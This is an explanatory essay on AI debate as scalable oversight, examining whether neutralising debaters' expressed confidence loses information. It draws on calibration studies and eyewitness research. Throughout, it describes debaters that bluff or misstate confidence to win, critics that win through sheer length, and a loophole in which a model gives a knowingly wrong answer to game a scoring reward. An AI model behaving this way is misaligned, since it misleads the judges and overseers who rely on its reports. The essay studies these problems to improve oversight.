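# Whether flattening expressed confidence in AI debate throws away useful information

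## What does it mean to flatten confidence in an AI debate, and why do it?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot easily check. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a less capable model, reads the exchange and picks one. Flattening is an optional step in which a separate writer or model restates both sides in the same neutral tone before the judge reads them, so that the wording no longer shows how sure either debater is. This prevents a debater from winning by sounding certain, but it also prevents an honest debater from telling the judge which of its claims are solid and which are guesses.

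### The debate set-up

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the original game. Two debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first says that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who would not have thought of the passport can still weigh the point once a debater raises it.

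The scheme rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, they hope, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and a judge can supervise debaters far more capable than itself. They treat the claim as an empirical one, and results since then have been mixed. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) reports that in debates between people that an OpenAI team ran in 2019, the dishonest debater could often dodge questions and steer the exchange away from the weak parts of its case. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while model judges' accuracy rose in some settings and fell in others.

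Tone is a problem in debate training because it can affect the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic of the solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times, and each side's share of the votes became its reward, so if six votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The correct answer is not used to calculate the reward, so if a turn of phrase sways a vote, training rewards that phrase. Debate held up better in their experiments than training a solver alone against the same judge, but it needed a word limit. Without one, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The limit fixed this but, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, left critics less room for nuance. Flattening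 confidence involves a similar trade-off, limiting the influence of tone but also the nuance that tone can convey.

Not everyone would agree that flattening confidence is necessary. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael was asked whether rewarding a debater for winning also rewards manipulation. He called this a common worry and said that debate has to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation, helped by good-faith rules that the judge enforces. On that view, an opponent can say that a claim is bluster, but this helps only if the judge listens.

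Researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes these from debate before a judge, where the participants address someone else who decides. Experiments also differ in who picks the sides. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree with the proposed answer, but many other researchers assign the sides, so one debater must defend an answer it may think is false. If it does think so, stating its confidence frankly would undermine its own case.

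### Where the rewriting step sits, with an example

In an ordinary debate, the judge reads the debaters' own text. Flattening puts a rewriter between them, which keeps each side's claims, evidence and order but removes the words that signal certainty. These are hedges, such as "possibly", which lower the certainty a sentence expresses, and boosters, such as "definitely", which raise it. If the debaters are in training, their reward comes from the verdict on the rewritten text, so boosters that the rewriter removes can't increase it.

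Suppose the question is whether a new antibiotic or a new detergent caused a patient's rash. Both debaters have read the clinic's notes and the judge has not. The debater for the antibiotic writes:

> I am about 80 per cent sure the antibiotic caused the rash. The rash definitely appeared after the first dose, as the nurse recorded clear skin that morning. The family almost certainly changed detergent weeks earlier. The mild fever possibly points to a drug reaction too.

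After flattening, the judge reads:

> The antibiotic caused the rash. The rash appeared after the first dose, and the nurse had recorded clear skin that morning. The family changed detergent weeks earlier. The mild fever also points to a drug reaction.

| Claim | Words removed | What the judge no longer learns |
|---|---|---|
| The antibiotic caused the rash | "about 80 per cent" | The debater gives its own side one chance in five of being wrong |
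| The rash appeared after the first dose | "definitely" | Very little, since the nurse's record is still in the text |
| The family changed detergent weeks earlier | "almost certainly" | The debater is nearly sure of this, though it gives no reason |
| The mild fever points to a drug reaction | "possibly" | The debater regards this as its weakest point |

The 80 per cent is answer-level confidence, the debater's confidence that its side of the debate is right. The other three markers express claim-level confidence, which is confidence in single statements within the argument. Deleting the booster from the claim about the nurse's record loses almost nothing, because the text already contains the ground for that claim. The claim about the fever loses the most, since without "possibly" it sounds as certain as the others. A rewrite that deletes hedges can therefore make a weak claim look stronger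 than its author meant, even though the tone is neutral.

A second debater has the same notes and makes the same four claims. It privately thinks it has only a 50 per cent chance of being right, but it writes "without any doubt" in front of each claim. This is bluffing, which means expressing more confidence than one has in order to win. Flattening makes its argument word for word the same as the honest one, so the bluff gains nothing, as intended. But the judge can also no longer tell a debater that is 80 per cent sure from one that is guessing.

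### The case for flattening

The idea has a precedent in human writing. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that neutral writers restate the common arguments on a subject in one standard style, so that readers would have a better chance of judging the logic. He argued that essays and academic papers convey their authors' charisma and status along with their arguments, and that readers who think they correct for this probably don't.

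For AI debate in particular, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, supply fresh evidence that manner can move a verdict. They took four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Every story had one plain debate. To make the others, the team rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal around a manipulation and left the opponent's text alone. They used four manipulations:

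- anchoring, which keeps pulling the judge back to one early fact as the point of reference
- logical fallacies, such as the straw man
- professional-sounding jargon that adds no substance
- verbosity

The researchers applied each manipulation in favor of the culprit's accuser in some debates and the innocent suspect's accuser in others, so they could separate its effect from that of the truth. Each of 369 participants read one of the 68 debates and named who they thought was guilty, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

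Verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between how often judges chose a side when it used the manipulation and how often they chose it when its opponent did, so the full difference is about 17 points. Only 30 per cent of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other participants. This is a correlation, but it fits the case for editing the text before the judge sees it.

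The study supports flattening confidence less strongly than the headline figure suggests. Confident tone was not one of the four manipulations, and the study was designed to keep it out. Under the instructions to the debating models, style could change how an argument connected its facts, but not its evidence, conclusion or certainty. Liu and colleagues thus treated certainty as part of an argument's content, whereas flattening treats it as style. Their quality check also scored both sides on clear and confident delivery, among other things, and they sent back debates in which either side fell short. So we cannot learn from this experiment how much a word like "definitely" sways a judge, though there is separate evidence on this from people and from models.

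No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect. The four estimates range from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and only the pooled effect of 8.6 points is clear. The verbose versions also gave the manipulated side an extra reason with its own facts, and a judge swayed by that reason was not obviously making a mistake. The team kept only manipulated debates that had moved at least one of six language models toward the manipulated side and none away from it, so the pooled effect is for manipulations that had already worked on at least one model. A neutral rewrite would have removed the jargon but not the straw men.

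A simpler alternative is to tell the judge to ignore how the arguments are presented. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instructed its AI judges to disregard presentation style and consider only the substance of the arguments. Liu and colleagues also propose remedies that work on the judge, such as checklists and scoring rubrics. With these approaches, the judge still sees the original wording, including the hedges, so they work only as well as the judge can follow the instructions. Flattening avoids that dependence, but it requires a rewriter that can distinguish expressions of confidence from conditions that are part of the claim.

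### Calibration, discrimination and proper scoring rules

The value of the deleted words depends on how well they tracked the truth, which they can do in two separate ways.

Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often claims made with that confidence are true. A debater that assigns 80 per cent confidence to each of 100 claims is calibrated at that level if 80 of them are true, and overconfident if only 60 are. The term also applies to judges. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked their judges for probabilities instead of verdicts alone, reasoning that debate stays useful if a judge who has learned little from an exchange can report low confidence.

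Discrimination is how well confidence separates true statements from false ones, whatever its average level. A debater might make ten claims, five true and five false, and state 95 per cent confidence in each true claim and 85 per cent in each false one. Its calibration is poor, since it averages 90 per cent confidence when only half its claims are true, but its discrimination is perfect, because a judge who knew its habits could sort all ten correctly. Another debater that stated 50 per cent for all ten would be perfectly calibrated, but its numbers wouldn't help the judge tell one claim from another. A judge deciding between two answers mostly needs discrimination. Calibration matters when the judge has no record of the debater's past statements and has to take the numbers at face value.

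A proper scoring rule is a reward for a stated probability that is highest, on average, when the speaker states its real one. The best-known example subtracts a squared error. If the debater states probability p, the reward is 1 − (1 − p)² when the claim turns out true and 1 − p² when it turns out false. Let the debater in the rash example really believe in its answer at 80 per cent. By its own lights, the average reward for each report is:

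- stating 80 per cent: 1 − (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64) = 0.84
- stating 100 per cent: 1 − (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.80
- stating 50 per cent: 1 − 0.25 = 0.75

In general, if the debater's real belief is q and its stated confidence is p, the expected reward is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)². The last term penalises misreporting and grows with the square of the gap between p and q. Many natural-looking rewards do not make honest reporting the best strategy. For example, if the reward is p when the debater is right and 1 − p when it is wrong, a debater that is 80 per cent confident averages 0.68 by reporting 80 per cent and 0.80 by reporting 100 per cent. A reward for winning the debate is even less suited to eliciting honest confidence, because it depends on the judge's verdict and never compares the stated confidence with the truth.

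### Three policies

A designer of AI debates can choose among three ways of handling expressed confidence.

1. **Leave the tone in.** The judge reads what the debaters wrote. This costs nothing and preserves every sincere hedge, and it trusts the opponent and the judge to deal with bluster.
2. **Flatten it.** The judge reads only the neutral rewrite, so that neither side can gain votes by sounding sure.
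3. **Flatten it and add a confidence field.** The judge reads the neutral rewrite along with a separate, standard slot in which each debater states its confidence. The honest debater's 80 per cent then survives the rewrite, in a form that a scoring rule can check wherever the true answer later comes to light.

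## What can a debater's confidence tell a judge that its argument does not?

A debater usually knows more than its argument contains, because it may be writing under a word limit and may have read documents that the judge has not. Its confidence can summarize part of the evidence it left out. In the rash example, the debater for the antibiotic wrote that the family had "almost certainly" changed detergent weeks earlier, and gave no reason. A judge with grounds to trust the debater learns something from those two words that the rest of the argument does not contain. How much a judge can learn this way depends on what the debater is confident about.

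### Four things a debater can be confident about

| Confidence in | Example from the rash debate | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The assigned answer | "I am 80 per cent sure the antibiotic caused the rash" | The true cause of the rash |
| A single claim | "The family almost certainly changed detergent weeks earlier" | A dated receipt for the detergent |
| The quality of a source | "The nurse's note is more reliable than the family's memory" | How often such notes and memories prove accurate |
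| The chance of winning | "The judge will probably side with me" | The verdict |

Confidence in a source affects several claims at once. If the nurse's notes are unreliable, both the clear skin that morning and the timing of the rash become doubtful. A judge who treated them as independent evidence would count the same source twice.

The chance of winning is the easiest of the four to check, since every debate ends in a verdict, but it reveals the least about the question because it also depends on how often the judge errs. Suppose a judge picks the right answer in 70 per cent of debates. A debater that gives its answer an 80 per cent chance of being right should forecast a 62 per cent chance of winning (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). A debater that gives its answer no chance of being right should still forecast 30 per cent.

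### Why the assigned answer is a poor thing to ask about

A judge would most like to know how likely each answer is to be right, but a debater assigned to defend one answer can hardly be expected to report this honestly. Suppose the antibiotic did cause the rash, the experimenter has told one model to argue for the detergent, and both models can work out the truth from the clinic's notes. If both were honest, the debater for the antibiotic would report about 95 per cent confidence in its answer and the debater for the detergent about 5 per cent, and the judge could give a verdict without reading either argument. But the debater for the detergent is rewarded for winning, and an honest report would concede the debate, so it has a strong incentive to report a high number instead.

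The judge can detect some misreporting. If only two answers are possible and both debaters have the same evidence, their stated confidence in their own answers should add up to about 100 per cent. If they report 80 and 70 per cent, at least one has misjudged or bluffed, but the judge can't tell which from the figures alone.

The difficulty comes from assigning sides. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), several models answer a question, give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10, and revise after reading the others. No model has to defend an answer it no longer rates as likely to be correct, and training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence scores. A low score is useful to the group, and a model that reports its confidence honestly is not penalized for giving one.

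When the sides are fixed, it is more workable for debaters to state their confidence in each claim. The debater arguing for the detergent can say it is sure the family changed brands but unsure whether the new brand contains a known irritant, and still argue its case. The judge learns which points are reliable. If debaters state their confidence honestly, this should still favour the truth on average, because the side defending a false answer will usually have fewer relevant claims it can make firmly.

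This only reduces the problem. If a single claim settles the question, such as the result of an allergy test, confidence in that claim is effectively confidence in the answer. A debater trying to win also gains by overstating any claim that helps it. But it can be honest about most of its claims without conceding the debate.

### Uncertainty that belongs to the claim

Some expressions of uncertainty describe the world and not the speaker. "The drug may cause harm" is a claim about what the drug can do. Deleting "may" leaves "The drug causes harm", which is a stronger claim. If the drug harms one patient in a hundred, the original sentence is true, but the shortened one is false as most people would read it. An opponent could rebut the shortened version by showing that most patients come to no harm, but to rebut the original it would have to show that the drug is safe for everyone. By contrast,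 deleting "definitely" from "The drug definitely causes harm" leaves the claim about the drug unchanged.

Both kinds can occur in one sentence, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the drug harms one patient in a hundred." A careful rewriter would keep the one in a hundred, which describes the drug, and delete the 90 per cent, which describes the debater's belief. Words are harder to sort than numbers. When the debater in the rash example writes that the fever "possibly points to a drug reaction", it may mean that fever is an ambiguous symptom, which is a medical fact, or that the debater itself is unsure. A rewriter that sees only the text can't always tell which is meant.

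Any wording also conveys some level of confidence. Even a plain assertion implies that the speaker believes the claim, which is why the claim about the fever sounded stronger without "possibly".

### Why an ideal judge never gains from losing a signal

An ideal judge does at least as well with the original debate as with a neutral rewrite, because the judge can always imagine the rewrite and decide on that basis. The general form of this result goes back to Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed a restriction to experiments with a finite number of outcomes.

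To state it for debate, let P(t | w) be the probability that the judge sees text t when the truth is w. The rewriter turns t into a neutral text n with probability G(n | t), without knowing w. The judge who reads only the rewrite then sees n with probability

P′(n | w) = Σₜ G(n | t) P(t | w).

Statisticians call P′ a garbling of P. Blackwell's theorem is that P′ is a garbling of P if and only if every decision-maker does at least as well on average with P as with P′, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever they stand to gain or lose.

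For an ideal judge, then, keeping the tone is at least as good as flattening it. Flattening the tone and adding a confidence field is also at least as good as flattening alone, because the judge could ignore the field. The theorem does not rank the tone against the field, because neither is necessarily a garbling of the other. The field may contain a figure that the debater never put in its argument, and the original wording may contain hedges that the field leaves out.

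Three assumptions behind this result fail in debate:

- **The debaters write the same text whatever the judge does with it.** In training, they learn from the verdicts and change how they write.
- **The judge knows how the signal arises.** This means knowing how often this debater's "almost certainly" accompanies a true claim.
- **The judge draws the right conclusion from the signal.** Most of the participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment failed to identify which side had used a manipulation.

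*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models what happens when the first assumption fails. People manipulate data because they know how someone will use it, and the more strongly decisions depend on the data, the less informative the data become. A decision-maker therefore does better by committing in advance to give the data less weight than seems justified. Applied to debate, this supports a judge who discounts a debater's expressed confidence, but flattening goes further and gives it no weight.

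*Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) is a closer match to the rewriting step. It studies how much of a strategic sender's message the receiver should see when the receiver commits to a filter before the sender chooses what to send. A filter that passes on only a recommended action can always be designed to match the receiver's payoff from any other filter, so the best filter need not resemble a neutral rewrite.

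The second assumption is doubtful even when people mean to be honest. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* reports that numerous studies have found the same words or number can stand for very different degrees of uncertainty in different people. But *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reviews work in which partners' language for confidence converged over time, and pairs whose language converged more gained more accuracy. A judge who reads a single debate has no chance to adapt to the debaters in this way.

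An ideal judge who knew that a debater always bluffed would ignore the debater's confidence and lose nothing. So the case for flattening has to rest on how flattening affects the debaters or on the mistakes real judges make.

### An example with two sincere debaters

To see how much a judge can lose when debaters' honest confidence is flattened, suppose two debaters each have evidence on a question with two possible answers. Each debater's evidence is right either 60 or 90 per cent of the time, with equal chance and independently of the other's. Each argues for the answer its evidence supports and truthfully states how reliable that evidence is. They debate only when they disagree. The judge cannot assess the evidence, so it sides with the more confident debater, or tosses a coin if they are equally confident.

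Two debaters with 60 per cent evidence disagree when one is right and the other wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. For two with 90 per cent evidence, it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. In a mixed pair, the debater with better evidence is right and its opponent wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the reverse happens with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so they disagree with probability 0.42. Over 2,000 questions, the expected results are:

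| Evidence of the two debaters | Questions | Debates | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 500 | 240 | 120 |
| 90% and 90% | 500 | 90 | 45 |
| 60% and 90% | 1,000 | 420 | 360 |
| All | 2,000 | 750 | 525 |

The judge is right in 525 of 750 debates, or 70 per cent. If a rewriter removes the statements of confidence, the judge has no reason to prefer either side and is right 50 per cent of the time. The whole difference comes from the mixed pairs, where the judge sides with the more confident debater and is right 86 per cent of the time.

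The loss is as large as 20 points because the judge can learn nothing from the arguments. If the arguments revealed how good each debater's evidence was in a random half of the debates, flattening would reduce accuracy only to 60 per cent. The judge also needs debaters to report their confidence sincerely, because a bluffer that always claimed 90 per cent would win debates it should lose.

Even these honest figures would look too high to someone who checked them only against the debates. Debaters that state 90 per cent are right in only 75 per cent of their debates, and those that state 60 per cent are right in 33 per cent. They are calibrated over all 2,000 questions, but the debates include only the questions on which the two debaters disagreed, and an opponent's disagreement is evidence of a mistake. The debater that states the higher figure is still more likely to be right, and the judge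 in this example needs only the order of the two figures.

### Pairs of people who share confidence

People can use each other's confidence in much this way. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of participants two brief displays of striped patches, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each person first decided alone which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer. In 15 pairs whose members had similar ability, the joint choices followed the difference in contrast more reliably than the better member's own choices did.

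In another experiment, 14 pairs could share only their choices. When they disagreed, the computer picked one member at random to decide, and both then learned the right answer. These pairs did no better than their better member, although the feedback gave them a chance to learn who was more reliable. Another 11 pairs, who could talk but never learned the right answers, did beat their better member. The 14 pairs couldn't talk at all, so they lacked more than a way to share confidence. The conclusion that confidence made the difference therefore also depends on how well the researchers' model fitted the results.

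In that model, two people with sensitivities s₁ and s₂ reach a joint sensitivity of at most (s₁ + s₂)/√2 by sharing confidence, compared with (s₁ + s₂)/2 if they settle disagreements by a coin flip. If they are equally sensitive, sharing confidence raises their joint sensitivity by up to 41 per cent. But if one member's sensitivity is less than about 40 per cent of the other's, the pair does worse than its better member, because the weaker observer's confidence counts for too much. When the experimenters secretly added noise to one person's display, the average benefit disappeared, and most of the very unequal pairs did worse than their better member. Debates between two copies of one model are closer to the favourable case of equal sensitivities than debates between a strong model and a weak one.

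*Does interaction matter?* reports a test of the judge's rule in the worked example, siding with whoever is more confident. The rule was as accurate as discussion when two people were about equally reliable, and less accurate when they were not. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, applied the rule to people who never met, and it reproduced the benefit of working in pairs. But on items that most participants got wrong, it did worse than the better individual. Koriat's explanation is that people are more confident in judgements that more people share, and such judgements are usually but not always correct. Two models trained on similar text could likewise share a misconception.

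These participants shared a goal, and they could offer little argument about a patch they had seen for only 85 milliseconds. The results show that honest confidence can add information when arguments provide little.

### Eyewitnesses, and courts that flatten

Courts have faced a similar choice about eyewitness confidence. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, reanalysed experiments in which people watched a staged crime and then tried to identify the culprit in a line-up. They counted only identifications of the suspect, for which random choice would typically be right half the time. Across 15 experiments with a 100-point confidence scale, witnesses were right 63.7 per cent of the time when they stated confidence of 0 to 20, and 97.1 per cent of the time when they stated 90 to 100. On this measure, low confidence was badly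 calibrated because it understated the witnesses' accuracy, but it still marked the identifications that were more likely to be wrong.

The finding applies to a witness's first statement of confidence, taken immediately after a fair line-up run by someone who does not know which person is the suspect. Later statements are much less informative. If an officer says "Good, you identified the suspect" to a witness who has chosen wrongly, the witness's confidence rises by about one standard deviation. It rises less when the witness was right, so the remark weakens the link between confidence and accuracy. Preparing for cross-examination also inflates confidence. This is worrying for debate, because a debater writes to withstand an opponent.

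Jennifer Thompson took nearly five minutes to pick Ronald Cotton from a set of photographs and then said, "I think this is the guy." By his trial in 1985 she was certain. The court convicted him largely on her testimony, but DNA evidence cleared him after he had spent more than ten years in prison.

Several American courts have responded to such cases with something close to flattening. New Jersey instructs jurors that confidence is generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy, and Georgia's Supreme Court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they may consider a witness's certainty. Wixted and Wells object that this also discards the warning in a hesitant first statement. A jury that disregards confidence may trust an identification made in good light and at close range without knowing that the witness was unsure. Wixted and Wells would instead have the police record the first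 statement. The nearest equivalent in debate would be a confidence figure that the model gives before it learns which side it must defend.

Newer evidence supports the main finding. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) compared 348 real identification procedures in Houston with a laboratory study of 6,230 people. In both, confidence predicted accuracy, and witnesses with a poor view made far fewer high-confidence identifications, but those few were still accurate. The Houston figures are estimates from a statistical model, since nobody knows for certain which suspects were guilty. The paper also leaves open what happens under extremely poor conditions.

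Wixted and Wells also assume that the witness is honest. Unlike most eyewitnesses, a debater has a stake in the verdict, because its reward depends on it. How well language models' stated confidence predicts whether they are right, even without that incentive, is a separate empirical question.

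## How well does the confidence that language models state track the truth?

Language models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, but their stated confidence often carries some information about which answers are right. How much information it carries depends on the model, the subject and the training. The clearest measurements come from ordinary question answering, where a model states its confidence as a number and has no opponent to beat.

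### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Researchers usually report calibration as expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bands by stated confidence and, in each band, compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. The error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each band, and zero means perfect calibration.

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence unrelated to the truth scores 0.5, and confidence that is always higher for right answers scores 1. The debater described earlier that stated 95 per cent for its five true claims and 85 per cent for its five false ones has an AUROC of 1, but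 its calibration error is 0.45, because the gap between confidence and accuracy is 5 points in one band and 85 in the other. The debater that stated 50 per cent for everything has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

The Brier score measures the two properties together. It is the squared error from the scoring rule described earlier, averaged over all the answers, so a lower score is better.

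### Ordinary questions

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., July 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25 per cent confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Opus 4.6 tended to understate its confidence, but its more confident answers were more often right. A quarter of the questions asked for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, so the scores partly measure how readily models admit ignorance.

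Newer models do not all do better. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a folder of invented financial documents and asked 41 questions about it, three times each. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it held many irrelevant ones too. The contrast between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 was the sharpest:

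| Model and folder | Answers stated at 90–100% | Share of those that were right | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents only | 123 of 123 | 82.9% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 118 of 123 | 81.4% | 0.57 |
| Fable 5, relevant documents only | 97 of 123 | 94.8% | 0.72 |
| Fable 5, full folder | 81 of 118 | 88.9% | 0.70 |

The AUROC values come from the counts of right and wrong answers in the four confidence bands that Sánchez reports, so they ignore differences within a band, such as 95 against 99. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 per cent confidence on average in its top band, which makes it overconfident by some 16 points. Its stated confidence also hardly varied, which matters more to a judge. The true overconfidence is probably smaller, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million".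 Across the six models in the study, 72 per cent of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading cut that to about 50 per cent.

One model's calibration can also change with the subject. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on proofs and found that GPT-5.2 had an average calibration error of 0.12, and only 0.008 at its highest level of confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on forecasting questions from a prediction market and found that GPT-5.2, on a high reasoning setting, was the worst calibrated. The models' average confidence ranged from 74 to 82 per cent, and their accuracy from 65 to 69 per cent. A judge who learned to trust a debater's confidence on mathematics would therefore have little reason to trust it on predictions.

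Longer reasoning does not reliably make a model's stated confidence track the truth better. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to about 0.12 with more. But the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes work in which long chains of reasoning made models more accurate but worse at assessing their own answers.

### Confidence that reflects only how hard the question is

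Stated confidence with a good AUROC may still be of little use in a debate. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that a model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicts another model's performance about as well as it predicts the model's own. Stated confidence may therefore largely reflect which questions are hard for models in general.

Suppose a model is right on 90 per cent of easy questions and 60 per cent of hard ones, and states those figures as its confidence. On an equal mix of the two, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.70. The two sincere debaters in the last section's worked example had the same AUROC, and their figures raised the judge's accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent. But when two copies of this model disagree about a hard question, both state 60 per cent, so their figures don't help the judge tell which one is right.

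The ability to tell hard claims from easy ones is more useful for judging single claims. A debater with this ability can warn the judge which parts of its own argument are most likely to be wrong, even if its opponent would have given the same warning.

### Training with a scoring rule

Much of the overconfidence comes from how developers train models. The usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and stated confidence has no effect. Two research teams added a proper scoring rule to the reward, so that a model scores best on average by stating its actual confidence.

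In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B answer trivia questions and state its confidence from 0 to 10. They converted this to a probability p and trained the model with a reward of log p for a right answer and log(1 − p) for a wrong one. They compare this to betting, since high confidence gains more when the answer is right and loses much more when it is wrong. Before training, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.59, while the probability it assigned to the words of its own answer had an AUROC of 0.78, so the stated confidence left out useful information. Training raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.86.

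Such a reward has a loophole if it also shapes the answers. A model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state zero confidence and collect a perfect score. Bani-Harouni and colleagues closed it by fixing each answer before the confidence step, so that training changed only the confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained both together with the reward

R = c − (p − c)²,

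where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states that chance honestly, the average reward is q − q(1 − q) = q². A deliberately wrong answer earns zero, and the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score would not work in this formula, because its penalties have no limit. An answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, which is less than the zero for a deliberate mistake.

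In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the model without the scoring rule and the second is for the model trained with it. Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, and their first figure is for the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Study and test | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, trivia (used in training) | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
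| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, medical questions (new) | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, common-sense questions (new) | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |
| Damani and colleagues, questions combining several facts (used in training) | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Damani and colleagues, six other sets (new) | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |

Accuracy on the training subjects hardly changed in either study. Reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward raised Qwen's calibration error on the six new sets from 0.40 to 0.46. Asking the trained model to reason about its uncertainty only cut its error on the training subject from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from changing the reward.

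The results on new subjects matter most for debate, because a scoring rule needs questions with known answers and debate is meant for questions that supervisors cannot easily check. The training would have to carry over from the first kind of question to the second. Discrimination improved on every new test in the table. Calibration error fell by about three-quarters on the medical questions and by more than half on the six other sets, but did not fall on the common-sense questions. On new subjects, Damani and colleagues' model still sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers, so that its confidence in them added up to more than 100 per cent. Both teams worked with models of at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

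A record of past results can correct a model's stated confidence without retraining. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, looked up 50 similar tasks on which the model had stated similar confidence and counted how many it got right. If a model states 90 per cent confidence on tasks it gets right six times in ten, its corrected figure is 60 per cent. The team then showed the model its record, asked for a new estimate and averaged that estimate with the corrected figure. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the average separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as checking agreement among ten new answers, with a tenth of the computation needed to generate them. Another model's record usually worked almost as well, except where the two models made different mistakes. A judge could correct a debater's figures in the same way if it had access to graded answers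 to similar questions.

### Confidence in winning a debate

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* is the most direct study of what happens to a model's confidence when it has an opponent. Its two researchers ran 60 debates in each of four conditions, using six policy motions and ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Both debaters wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech they bet between 0 and 100 on winning. In three conditions the bets were private. The models also wrote their reasons privately, and the researchers checked whether any probability stated there matched the bet.

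| Condition | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% | Bets that did not match a number in the private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% | 9.4% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% | 17.6% |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% | 15.9% |
| Copies shown each other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 20.4% |

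Since only one side can win, calibrated bets would average 50 per cent across the two sides over many debates, and the average would not rise from one round to the next. In a particular debate, both sides might have good reason for optimism, because each bet without seeing its opponent's latest speech. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, averaging 65 per cent, but their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

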